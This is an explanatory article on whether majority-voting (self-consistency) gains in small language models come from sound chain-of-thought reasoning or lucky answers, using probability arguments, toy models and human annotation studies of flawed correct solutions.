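# Whether Voting Gains in Small Language Models Come from Sound Reasoning or Lucky Answers

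## How voting works and how a right answer can be unsound

Self-consistency, or majority voting, is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. The user asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent final answer. On tests of arithmetic, science and common sense, that answer is often right when a single attempt would have been wrong. The voting gain is the resulting improvement in accuracy, and researchers usually compute it from final answers alone. But a model can reach a right answer by valid steps, by errors that cancel out, by a habit that works on some questions and fails on others, or by a guess. The question is how much of the voting gain in small models, those with up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), comes from valid reasoning and how much from luck.

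### Five chains and a count

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability, so the model produces the same text every time. This is called greedy decoding. At a temperature above zero, the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. One unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the text, so repeated runs on the same question differ.

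The text in question is a chain of thought, the written steps that come before the final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples, steps included, in front of the question. One of their test problems, from the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school word problems, has 36 penguins sunbathing. One-third go for a swim, another one-third go into a cave to eat, and the solver must find how many are still sunbathing. The answer is 12. Suppose a model samples five chains for it (these are made-up examples):

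| Chain | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 ÷ 3 = 12 swim, 12 more eat, 36 − 12 − 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 swim, which leaves 24; a third of 24 is 8; 24 − 8 = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | Two-thirds have gone, so one-third stays; 36 ÷ 3 = 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 swim; 36 − 12 = 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 swim; 12 eat | 12 |

A small program then extracts the answers, typically by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". It counts three votes for 12 and one each for 16 and 24, and returns 12. Chains 1, 3 and 5 are the supporters of the winning answer. Single-sample accuracy, the average share of chains that end in the right answer, is 60% on this question, and the voted answer is correct.

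Two votes would have been enough here, since the wrong answers split. This is common in very small models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew five chains per question from Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and got 3.8 different answers on average. On 72% of the questions, the winning answer had at most two votes. With so few votes, it matters a good deal whether one of the chains reached the answer by accident.

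### Why agreement should favour the right answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method and gave the argument for it. A problem that needs thought usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, so valid chains agree at the end even when they differ along the way. Mistakes can happen at any step and lead anywhere, so wrong chains should scatter. The table behaves in just this way: chains 1 and 3 take different routes to 12, while chains 2 and 4 misread the problem differently and end up apart. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about reasoning processes. The rule they applied has no reasoning in it:

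â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when that answer is a and zero otherwise. The formula does not include the steps, so chain 5 counts as much as chain 1.

In the best-known result, now dated, voting over 40 sampled chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% comes from greedy decoding, which can differ in accuracy from a single sampled chain, and the choice of baseline can change the size of the gain considerably. Wang and colleagues' own results for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, show this on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, one sampled chain averaged 19.7%, and a vote over 40 chains scored 26.9%. The gain from voting is therefore 3.3 points over greedy decoding and 7.2 points over a single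 sampled chain.

Instruction on the method still follows the 2022 argument. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly explains that the right answer can win the vote even when a model has only a 30% chance of producing a correct chain, provided its wrong answers are diverse enough. It also states that accuracy always improves with more samples, which is not true in general. When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong result more certain. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 chains per question from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, because the chance of a right answer rose a great deal on a few questions.

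The assumption that mistakes scatter does not always hold. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how often two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem match, and found that they match more often when the same model uses reasoning than when it does not. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical steps, makes the general point that voting removes noise but reinforces a wrong rule that the model applies consistently.

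Neither objection addresses the other half of the argument, that chains agreeing on the *right* answer do so because they reason correctly. Wang and colleagues were not fully convinced of this themselves. In their discussion they warned that models sometimes write "incorrect or nonsensical reasoning paths", and cited a chain that correctly answered a question about two cities called Albany but gave inexact population figures for both.

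A worse case appears in the paper's appendix, among the examples of voting correcting a greedy mistake. The question asks whether Florida has the most sunlight energy available in March, June, September or December. PaLM's greedy chain said the Earth is closest to the Sun in December and answered December. Two sampled chains correctly answered June, but both reasoned that the Earth, or Florida, is closer to the Sun in June. The Earth is closest in early January, and Florida gets more sunlight in summer because the Earth's axis is tilted. Voting therefore chose a correct answer that two chains had reached from the same false premise, over a wrong answer from a chain that was more accurate about the distance.

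### Four ways to arrive at 12

In the penguin example, chain 1 is sound because each step is valid and the steps together lead to the answer. Chain 3 is also sound, but shorter.

A chain can reach the right answer when two errors cancel. Suppose it puts a third of 36 at 13, adds 13 and 13 to get 24, and subtracts 24 from 36 to get 12. The division and the sum are both wrong, but the second error undoes the first. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. Advani remarks only on the wrong multiplier, but the product is also wrong (80 × 0.2 is 16), and the two errors cancel. This kind of luck should be hard to repeat, since a fresh sample would have to make two matching errors again.

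Chain 5 is a different case and closely follows a real output from LaMDA 137B, an older Google model. The model calculated one-third as 12 and another third as 12, then answered 12 without working out how many penguins were left. Wei and colleagues labelled the answer "correct by chance". But if the model repeats the last number it computed, it will reach 12 on every run, so the answer isn't due to chance. An invalid route that a model takes repeatedly is a shortcut. If the fractions were quarters, this one would give 9 when 18 penguins remain. A single chain isn't enough to tell whether the model has such a habit or slipped once. The model may also have worked out that one-third must remain and left out that step. Wei and colleagues counted two other chains as correct although they omitted parts of an equation, so whether a chain is judged unsound or merely terse depends partly on the reader.

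The last case is the blind guess, an answer drawn without regard to the question and without favouring any option. If the penguin problem offered four options, 8, 12, 16 and 24, a chain might ramble about cold water and then settle on 12. One such guess in four would be right. Without options, a blind guess has almost no chance of being right. Wei and colleagues gave this as the likely reason why most of the correct GSM8K chains they read were valid, and they thought accidental success much more likely in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) found incorrect chains behind some correct multiple-choice answers. UL2's 19.7% on questions with five options, cited above, is about what guessing would give, so a right answer from one of those chains is very little evidence that its steps are sound. A guess that leans towards 12 because small round-looking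 numbers are often right is not blind, and it behaves under voting like a shortcut.

All of these except the sound chain are lucky chains, meaning that the final answer is right but does not follow from valid steps. Some lucky chains come from shortcuts that the model repeats, and others come from one-off accidents. The difference matters because voting favors repeated answers, as the next section explains precisely using probability theory.

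### Valid steps and working steps

An answer key is enough to tell whether a chain's answer is right, but checking whether its steps are valid takes a step checker, meaning a person, model or program that judges them. Neither the key nor the checker can show whether the written steps produced the answer.

Researchers call this property faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as the extent to which the steps in a chain correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of the paths information takes from the prompt to the answer. In a faithful case the information goes through the chain, but in an unfaithful one it can also go directly to the answer, so the chain does not fully account for the answer.

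Soundness and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A model that was trained on the penguin problem might recall the answer 12 and write a flawless solution around it, which would be sound but unfaithful. If a model answers by repeating the problem's last number and writes that it did so, its chain is faithful but unsound. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) count a chain as faithful when it truthfully represents flawed but genuine reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) instead makes soundness one of four requirements for faithfulness, along with the causal relevance of the steps, the dependence of the conclusion on them, and completeness. Separating the two is more useful here because a reader can judge soundness from the page, while judging faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*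 (2026) describes one such experiment, in which the model is asked for the answer with no chain. If the answer stays the same, the chain may have been unnecessary.

The argument for voting implicitly depends on this third question. Wang and colleagues treated agreement as evidence because it came from different routes. If the model's answer is already fixed at 12 by the time it has read the problem, forty chains repeat one judgement in different words, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, even if every chain is valid.

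### The claim about small models

All of this applies to models of any size, but people press the question for small models because voting seems especially useful there. A phone or laptop cannot hold a very large model, but it can run a small one five times. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) lists voting among the simplest ways to raise accuracy without changing the parameters, and *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported that Llama2-13B with 15 samples was comparable to Llama2-70B. More recently, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) advises practitioners with small models and a fixed budget to sample and vote rather than have the models debate. If the extra right answers are lucky, a small model with voting can match a larger model's score without reasoning as well.

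It remains unclear how well voting can make up for a model's small size. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Voting improved its scores by between 0% (in mathematics) and 19% (in engineering). In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 350% higher than the smaller one.

Small models also have more room to improve, since a model that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60 points and one at 95% can gain only five. But Wang and colleagues found smaller gains in smaller models, with UL2 rising only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. The models of 2022 were much weaker at this kind of problem than current ones. LaMDA at 8 billion parameters solved 1.6% of GSM8K when it wrote chains, while Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a sixteenth of the size, solves 39% of the 200 test questions that Yang and colleagues used. Even so, when Yang and colleagues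 tested two model families on two mathematics benchmarks, voting over five chains changed accuracy by between −3 and +7 points compared with greedy decoding. Each figure rests on 200 questions and a single sampling run, so the 3-point loss amounts to six questions.

The claim being tested has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the voting gain in small models is mostly luck, meaning that on most of the questions that voting wins, the right answer would have lost without its lucky chains. In the weak form, this is true of some of those questions, so part of the gain depends on unsound chains. A right answer can have a lucky vote without depending on it. In the penguin vote, if chain 5 is removed and the wrong chains are kept, 12 still wins with two votes against one for each of the other two answers. If chain 3 had also been lucky, removing both would have left a three-way tie.

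Counting the correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning does not settle either form of the question. Advani reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of the correct answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but those answers came from a single greedy chain per question, without voting. Suppose a model gets 40 questions in 100 right with a single chain, 20 of them by luck, and 50 right with voting. The ten extra answers could all have sound majorities behind them, or all lucky ones, and the count of lucky single-chain answers would still be 20.

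## What probability theory says about luck under voting

For a given question and fixed sampling settings, a single chain has some probability p(a) of ending in each possible answer a. This probability includes every way of reaching the answer, whether or not the reasoning is valid. If a model reaches 12 on the penguin problem by valid steps in a fifth of its chains and by accident in another fifth, p(12) is 40%. The probabilities p(a) determine how accurate the vote is. Whether that accuracy comes from luck depends on how often the chains that reach the right answer do so by accident.

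### The most probable answer wins in the end

When a program draws chains independently, the law of large numbers implies that the fraction of votes for each answer a approaches its probability p(a) as the number of chains N grows. The most probable answer therefore eventually takes the lead and keeps it. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states that the chance of the right answer winning tends to 1 if it is more probable than every other answer, to 0 if some wrong answer is more probable, and to 1/r if r answers, including the right one, tie for most probable.

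The result extends a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options and are each right with the same probability, above one half. If the number of voters is odd, the majority is at least as accurate as a single voter, never becomes less accurate when two more voters join, and approaches perfect accuracy as the group grows. With more than two options, it is enough for the right answer to be more likely than each wrong one.

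Over a whole test, then, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right as the number of chains grows. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They estimated it from a public log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, answering each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%. Voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 chains and hardly changed after that, although at least one chain was right on 88% of the problems. More than half the chains were right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the 45% came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. On such problems, a fairly small group of lucky chains could decide the vote. The analysis covers only final answers, so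 it shows a voting gain of about 18 percentage points but not how many of the winning chains were sound.

The same limit explains why voting can lower accuracy. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, on problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The right answer was 4, but the model produced 2 more often, and the vote's accuracy fell steadily as they added chains. Bahuguna found that voting lowered accuracy on more than half of a set of hard science questions, which would be expected if the model's most likely answer was wrong on most of them.

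No one can draw infinitely many chains, but a finite number can be used to estimate the result the vote approaches as more are drawn. *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies this limit and approximates it by adaptive sampling, in which a Bayes factor (a statistical measure of evidence) guides how many chains to draw.

### How many chains it takes

The speed depends on the margin γ, the probability of the leading answer minus that of the runner-up. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a short proof. Take the leading answer and one rival. Score a chain +1 if it votes for the leader, −1 if it votes for the rival and 0 otherwise. The total over N chains averages at least γN, and the rival can draw level only if the total falls to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms strays from its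 average, puts the probability of that at no more than e^(−Nγ²/2). With M possible answers there are M − 1 rivals, so

P(the most probable answer wins) ≥ 1 − (M − 1) e^(−Nγ²/2)

The formula depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of chains needed for the same guarantee. It also overstates how many chains are needed. For a question with two possible answers and a 60% chance of the right one, the margin is 20 points and the formula requires 116 chains to guarantee 90% accuracy. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) calculates from the binomial distribution that about 40 are enough. *Debate or Vote* (2025) derives a related bound that applies only when the number of chains exceeds the number of possible answers divided by the squared margin, which is 50 here.

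Even 40 chains is a lot for a phone. A vote over five is usually far from its limit, and the result can mislead, because different questions approach their limits at different speeds. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, analysed this for questions with two possible answers. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the outcome only when the existing count is one vote away from a tie, and the resulting change in accuracy on a question where each chain is right with probability q is

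C(2n+1, n+1) · [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) · (2q − 1)

where C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 items from 2n + 1. The last factor gives the direction: up when q is above one half, down when it is below. The middle factor shrinks as votes accumulate, but it shrinks most slowly for questions with q near one half, so those questions dominate the later changes.

In one of Liu's examples, a model is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so its single-sample accuracy is 60%. Three votes give 62.4% and five give 63.0%, which looks like a modest but real gain from voting. With more votes, accuracy falls back to 60%, because it has little room left to rise on the first group of questions and keeps falling on the second. Liu also constructs five mixes of questions with the same single-sample accuracy, 75%, but different voting curves: one stays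 flat, one falls, one rises slowly, one dips and then recovers, and one rises and then falls. A small gain at five votes is therefore weak evidence about what the model's most common answers are, and even weaker evidence about how it reaches them.

### When the votes are not independent

People often object that chains from one model are not independent, because the model makes the same mistakes again and again. The usual correction comes from survey statistics, where answers from members of one household count for less than answers from strangers:

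effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of two chains. At ρ = 0, the effective number of votes is N. At any positive ρ, it never exceeds 1/ρ. Nitarach (2026) applies the formula to voting in *Model Capability Dominates* and notes that eight attempts at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

The result depends on which correlation is used. Bay and Yearick found ρ of about 0.40 when they pooled all the problems in the Llama-3.2-1B log. That value would reduce a vote over 40 chains to 2.4 effective votes, but nearly all of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between problems. Two chains tend to be both right on an easy problem and both wrong on a hard one, even when the program draws them independently. To isolate the dependence that remains once the problem is fixed, Bay and Yearick compared five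 separate sampling sessions on the same problems. They got a correlation of about 0.0007, which gives 39 effective votes for 40 chains.

Independently drawn chains still repeat mistakes, because when the distribution favours a particular wrong answer, giving it a high p(a), that answer will keep coming up. In the same log, the 256 answers to a problem were typically only as varied as 13 equally common ones. Describing this repetition as correlation wrongly suggests that drawing the chains more independently would help, when they are already independent.

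Nitarach also tried to measure ρ problem by problem, for several models with 20 billion parameters or more. All 19 estimates were negative, and he concluded that sampling at a high temperature had already removed the correlation. The estimates do not support that conclusion, because he computed each one from the votes on a single problem, using the same votes for both the average and the correlation. With N votes, that method always gives −1/(N − 1), regardless of how the model answers. The reported values of −0.143 for eight votes and −0.500 for three match this formula.

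Chains are genuinely dependent when they share something random. Suppose a program picks one of two prompt wordings at random for a session and uses it for every chain. On a question with two options, one wording makes a chain right 80% of the time and the other 40%, so a chain is right 60% of the time overall. The correlation is the variance of the success rate, 0.04, divided by 0.6 × 0.4, which gives 1/6, so the formula allows at most six effective votes. Six independent votes at 60% would be right 68% of the time. The actual vote's accuracy approaches 50% as chains are added, because the vote converges to the right answer under one wording and to the wrong answer under the other. Bay and Yearick state that the formula is exact for the precision of an accuracy estimate but does not determine which answer wins. For voting it is a rough warning, and the rest of this section assumes independent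 chains.

### Guesses cancel and shortcuts accumulate

A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and voting cannot improve on this. Each guess is equally likely to be any of the four options, so each option is equally likely to win the vote. If ties are broken at random, the right option wins 25% of the time, however many votes are cast.

Pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N chains is right, rises quickly with N by contrast, even for the blind guesser. The guesser's pass@N is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 76% at five chains and 94% at ten, and none of it reflects hidden ability. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@N comparison for this reason. Open-answer questions reduce the problem but do not always remove it. *INFUSER* keeps the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole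 numbers from 0 to 999, and uses up to 128 chains per question. A blind guesser over those thousand numbers would score 0.1% at one chain and 12% at 128.

Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability s and otherwise guesses blindly among four options. The right answer then has probability s + (1 − s)/4 and each wrong answer has probability (1 − s)/4, so the right answer leads by s. The guesses raise single-sample accuracy, but they don't affect the lead that decides the vote because they add the same amount to every option.

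On any given question, all of a shortcut's probability goes to a single answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Voting therefore strengthens the habit of repeating the last number both on the penguin problem with thirds, where it happens to be right, and on the version with quarters, where it is wrong.

Whether voting on a shortcut raises accuracy over a whole test therefore depends on how often the shortcut points to the right answer. For example, if each of four letters is correct equally often, a model that ignores the question and leans towards option C averages 25% with one chain or any number of votes, because its gains on questions where C is correct cancel its losses on the others. If C is correct more often than the other letters, voting raises accuracy even though the model still ignores the question.

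Dufour and colleagues found a similar effect when they had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct sort chemical reactions into classes. Ordinary voting never scored above 6.9%. They then made many randomly altered copies of the model, kept those that did best on 200 labelled examples and took a vote among them, which scored 24.9%. But that vote chose the most common class for 76% of the test reactions, and choosing it every time would have scored 31.9%. The improvement therefore came largely from favouring one answer, though selecting the copies also played a large part, so it was not due to voting alone.

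### Two models with the same accuracy

The difference between guesses and shortcuts is clearest in two invented models that both have a single-sample accuracy of 40% on some question.

On a question with four options, the guessing model reasons soundly in 20% of its chains and guesses blindly in the other 80%. A quarter of the guesses are right, so the right answer gets 20% of the votes from reasoning and 20% from luck, while each of the three wrong options gets 20%.

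On an open question, the shortcut model reasons soundly in 10% of its chains and takes a shortcut to the right answer in another 30%. It gives the same wrong answer in 25%, and each of the remaining 35% gives a different wrong answer.

In both models the right answer is the most probable, so accuracy tends to 100% as the number of votes grows. With five votes, the right answer gets three or more with probability 31.7% in either model, and then it always wins. It gets exactly two with probability 34.6%. In the guessing model, each of the other three votes then goes to one of three wrong options. The right answer loses if all three agree (one time in nine), ties if they split two to one (six in nine), and wins if they all differ (two in nine). Counting a tie as half a win, it wins 5/9 of these cases. If the right answer gets only one vote, it always loses, because four votes on three wrong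 options must include a matching pair. The guessing model's accuracy with five votes is therefore 50.9%.

In the shortcut model, the only wrong answer that can collect two votes is the favoured one, so the right answer wins 77.6% of the cases in which it has two. The right answer can also win with one vote if all five answers differ and the random tie-break picks it, which adds 2.3 points and brings the total to 60.9%. With five votes, the model with half as much sound reasoning gains 21 points from voting, compared with 11 for the other model, because its wrong answers are more scattered.

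Removing the lucky chains and recounting the votes shows what each gain depends on. The table gives the chance that the right answer wins. A draw with no chains left counts as wrong.

| Chains counted | One chain | Five chains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model, all chains | 40% | 51% | 100% |
| Guessing model, no guesses | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| Guessing model, no lucky guesses but all wrong ones | 20% | 25% | 25% |
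| Shortcut model, all chains | 40% | 61% | 100% |
| Shortcut model, no shortcut | 10% | 15% | 0% |

Removing its guesses makes the guessing model more accurate at five votes, because a single sound chain is then enough to win. Its gain from voting therefore does not depend on luck, even though half of its right answers are lucky. The guesses make the gain look smaller, because they raise the single-sample accuracy from which it is measured and then compete with sound answers in the vote.

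The shortcut model's gain from voting disappears when the shortcut is removed. Sound reasoning then gives the right answer in 10% of the chains, while the favoured wrong answer appears in 25%. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how often the right answer wins when a wrong answer is more likely. If the right answer has probability p₁ and the wrong answer has probability p₂, the right answer wins a vote over N chains with probability below e^(−N(√p₂ − √p₁)²). With 100 chains, that probability is under 3.5% here.

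The third row of the table shows a result that could mislead anyone who tries this on real data. If a step checker removes the right answers with bad reasoning and leaves every wrong answer in, the guessing model drops to a four-way tie and looks as dependent on luck as a model can be. This filter is biased because it discards correct guesses and keeps incorrect ones, although both came from the same process. The same procedure is fair for a shortcut that always leads to the right answer on the question at hand, because that shortcut produces no wrong answers. Removing every unsound chain, right or wrong, does not solve the problem either. It leaves both models with only sound chains, all of which give the right answer, so the models differ only in how often a draw yields no answer. A filtering experiment therefore needs some way to tell whether the right answers it removes came from guesses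 or from such a shortcut.

### Voting leaves the supporters as sound as before

On any one question, the chains that support a winning right answer are on average no sounder than right chains drawn singly, so voting does not favour good reasoning among the chains it keeps. This can be proved in a few steps.

Let σ be the probability that a chain is sound given that its final answer is right. Draw N independent chains and write down only their answers. Because the chains are independent, the answers of the other chains carry no information about the steps of this one. A chain with the right answer is therefore still sound with probability σ after the whole list of answers is known. The winner depends on that list and, in a tie, on a random pick that ignores the steps. So if the right answer wins with m supporters, the expected number of sound ones is mσ, and

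E[sound share of supporters | the list of answers] = mσ / m = σ

The result is σ for every m and N, so its average over all the lists in which the right answer wins is also σ.

For the guessing model σ is 20/40, or 50%, and for the shortcut model it is 10/40, or 25%. These expected sound shares are the same with one chain as with a thousand. Voting raises the guessing model's accuracy from 40% to 100%, but on average half of the chains supporting the right answer are still lucky. The size of the majority doesn't change the expected share either. Broad agreement may be a useful sign that an answer is right, but on a given question it gives no further information about whether a right chain used valid steps.

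The proof assumes that votes are counted without regard to the reasoning steps. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead weight each vote by the model's own confidence in the chain, which could favour either sound or unsound chains. The proof also assumes that σ stays the same from one sampling session to the next. Bay and Yearick's near-zero correlation gives some support to this assumption, but it concerns whether the answers were right, not whether the steps were valid.

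Other summaries of the supporters do change with N. The chance that at least one of m supporters is sound is 1 − (1 − σ)^m, which for the shortcut model is 25% with one supporter, 58% with three and 94% with ten. If an audit approves a voted answer whenever any supporter has valid steps, voting will seem to make reasoning more reliable, even though the model has only had more attempts. If the audit instead requires most supporters to be sound, voting will seem to make the same model's reasoning less reliable, because with σ at 25% a sound majority becomes rarer as m grows.

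Across a whole test the average sound share can move, because voting changes which questions the model gets right. Let V be the chance that the vote on question q is right, which for a single chain is just the chance that the chain is right. The sound share behind the right answers is then

S(N) = Σ V(q, N) σ(q) / Σ V(q, N)

with both sums over the questions. Each σ(q) stays fixed and the weights V shift towards questions where the right answer is the favourite.

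The shift can go either way. Suppose a test has two questions. On the first, which is the shortcut model's question, 40% of chains are right and a quarter of those are sound. On the second, the model reasons soundly to the right answer in 30% of chains but makes one particular mistake in 45%. Single-sample accuracy over the pair is 35%, and 40 of every 70 right chains, or 57%, are sound. With enough votes, the model gets the first question right every time and the second wrong every time, so accuracy rises to 50% and the sound share falls to 25%.

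Another test could use a different pair of questions. The first comes from the guessing model, where 40% of chains are right and half of those are sound. On the second, a shortcut gives the right answer in 30% of chains, no chain is sound, and 45% of chains again share one wrong answer. Voting again raises accuracy from 35% to 50%, but this time the sound share rises from 29% to 50%. Nobody could tell the two tests apart from their accuracy figures alone.

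## Solutions checked by hand

Someone has to read the chains to tell such tests apart. In three studies from 2024 and 2025, all of which included small models, people did this for mathematics problems with open answers, where blind guesses rarely succeed. They found few lucky chains in school arithmetic and many in olympiad problems. This evidence is mainly about how often right answers have flawed steps. Only one of the studies also checked the steps by hand as the number of chains grew, and it replaced the plain vote with methods that use a second model to score the chains.

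### What the annotators counted as a flaw

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested general-purpose Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and specialised Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5, 7 and 72 billion). (Yu Wang's group is not the one that introduced voting.) Annotators read solutions that ended in the right answer. They marked a solution as a false positive, the paper's term for a lucky chain, if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical error (such as an unjustified assumption), a miscalculation, or a misunderstanding of a concept or the problem. Logical errors were the most common. Annotators were allowed to ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake.

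One of the flawed solutions that Yu Wang and colleagues published came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. The problem concerns a function f(x) = ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, which is 17. The model proceeded as follows:

1. It evaluated the function at three points, f(0) = c, f(1) = a + b + c and f(½) = a/4 + b/2 + c, and noted that all three values lie between −1 and 1.
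2. It assumed that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1.
3. It solved these equations and got a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which add up to 17 in absolute value.
4. It checked that 8x² − 8x + 1 stays within the limits. The value is 1 at both ends and −1 at the lowest point.
5. It concluded that 17 is the maximum.

The algebra is correct, and step 4 shows that 17 is possible. Nothing shows that a larger total is impossible, so step 5 does not follow. The answer depends on the assumption in step 2, which the model did not justify. If each of the three values is 1 or −1, there are four patterns, counting a pattern and its full sign reversal as one. They give totals of 17, 11, 7 and 1, and the model picked the right pattern without comparing them.

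Still, the missing argument is short. The equations in step 1 imply that a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½) and b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1), so |a| and |b| are at most 8, and |c| is at most 1. The annotators called the solution a logical error, but a lenient teacher might call it incomplete. The rule about minor slips also leaves room for judgement. In another published example, the same model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, which is about 3.85, and miscalculated the sum as 3.32. The whole-number part is 3 either way, yet the paper presents this as a calculation error.

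Other solutions are lucky under any interpretation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give an example from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with a reward only for correct final answers. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this process it is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. The model counted each operation as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), is correct only because two rounds return every point to where it started. If the model regularly misreads the problem this way, the error is a shortcut and voting will strengthen it.

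Mang and colleagues' four annotators, helped by an automated first pass, sorted 131 flaws in this model's correct solutions into six types. The largest group, with 34, was operations the model used without checking their conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 15 were errors that did not affect the answer, which Yu Wang's annotators could have let pass. The measured rate of flawed solutions therefore depends on how strict the annotators were as well as on the model.

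### Harder problems, more flawed answers

The earliest of the three studies, now dated, gives the clearest picture of how flaws vary with difficulty. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions, using human judgements as the standard. They collected solutions from twelve Llama and Qwen models, seven of them small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution for comparison. They counted missing justifications as errors.

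| Problems | Right answers checked | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad level) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. This does not in itself distort the percentages, because each is a share of right answers only. Annotators found an error in 75.9% of all the Omni-MATH solutions, but that figure is a poor measure of how often the models make mistakes, because the researchers chose half of the solutions for their wrong answers. The 51.8% figure also doesn't mean that half of a model's attempts are lucky. If a model gets 20% of the problems right and its right answers are flawed at this rate, about 10% of its attempts are lucky.

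The balancing also affected which models the right answers came from. Strong models produce most of the right answers in an ordinary sample, but Zheng and colleagues spread their selection across models to avoid relying too much on the strongest or weakest. They also left the less accurate models out of the two olympiad sets. The percentages therefore apply to this chosen mixture of models, not to any one model.

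Discarding solutions that annotators disagreed on may also have biased the figures. Three people read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more read it until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the retained Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of those judged error-free but only 48% of those judged to have errors. Flawed solutions were therefore probably more likely to be discarded, which would make the published shares of flawed solutions too low.

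Zheng and colleagues report higher rates on harder problems for all the models, so the rise with difficulty does not seem to come from the mixture. Harder problems need longer solutions, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either. Error-free GSM8K solutions averaged about five steps, so a 3.5% share is roughly 0.7% per step. At that rate, only 5 or 6% of eight-step solutions would contain a wrong step. Yu Wang and colleagues found the same rise with difficulty for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Its lucky solutions were longer than its average right answer, but they were longer on the AIME than on Omni-MATH, even though Omni-MATH had a higher share of them.

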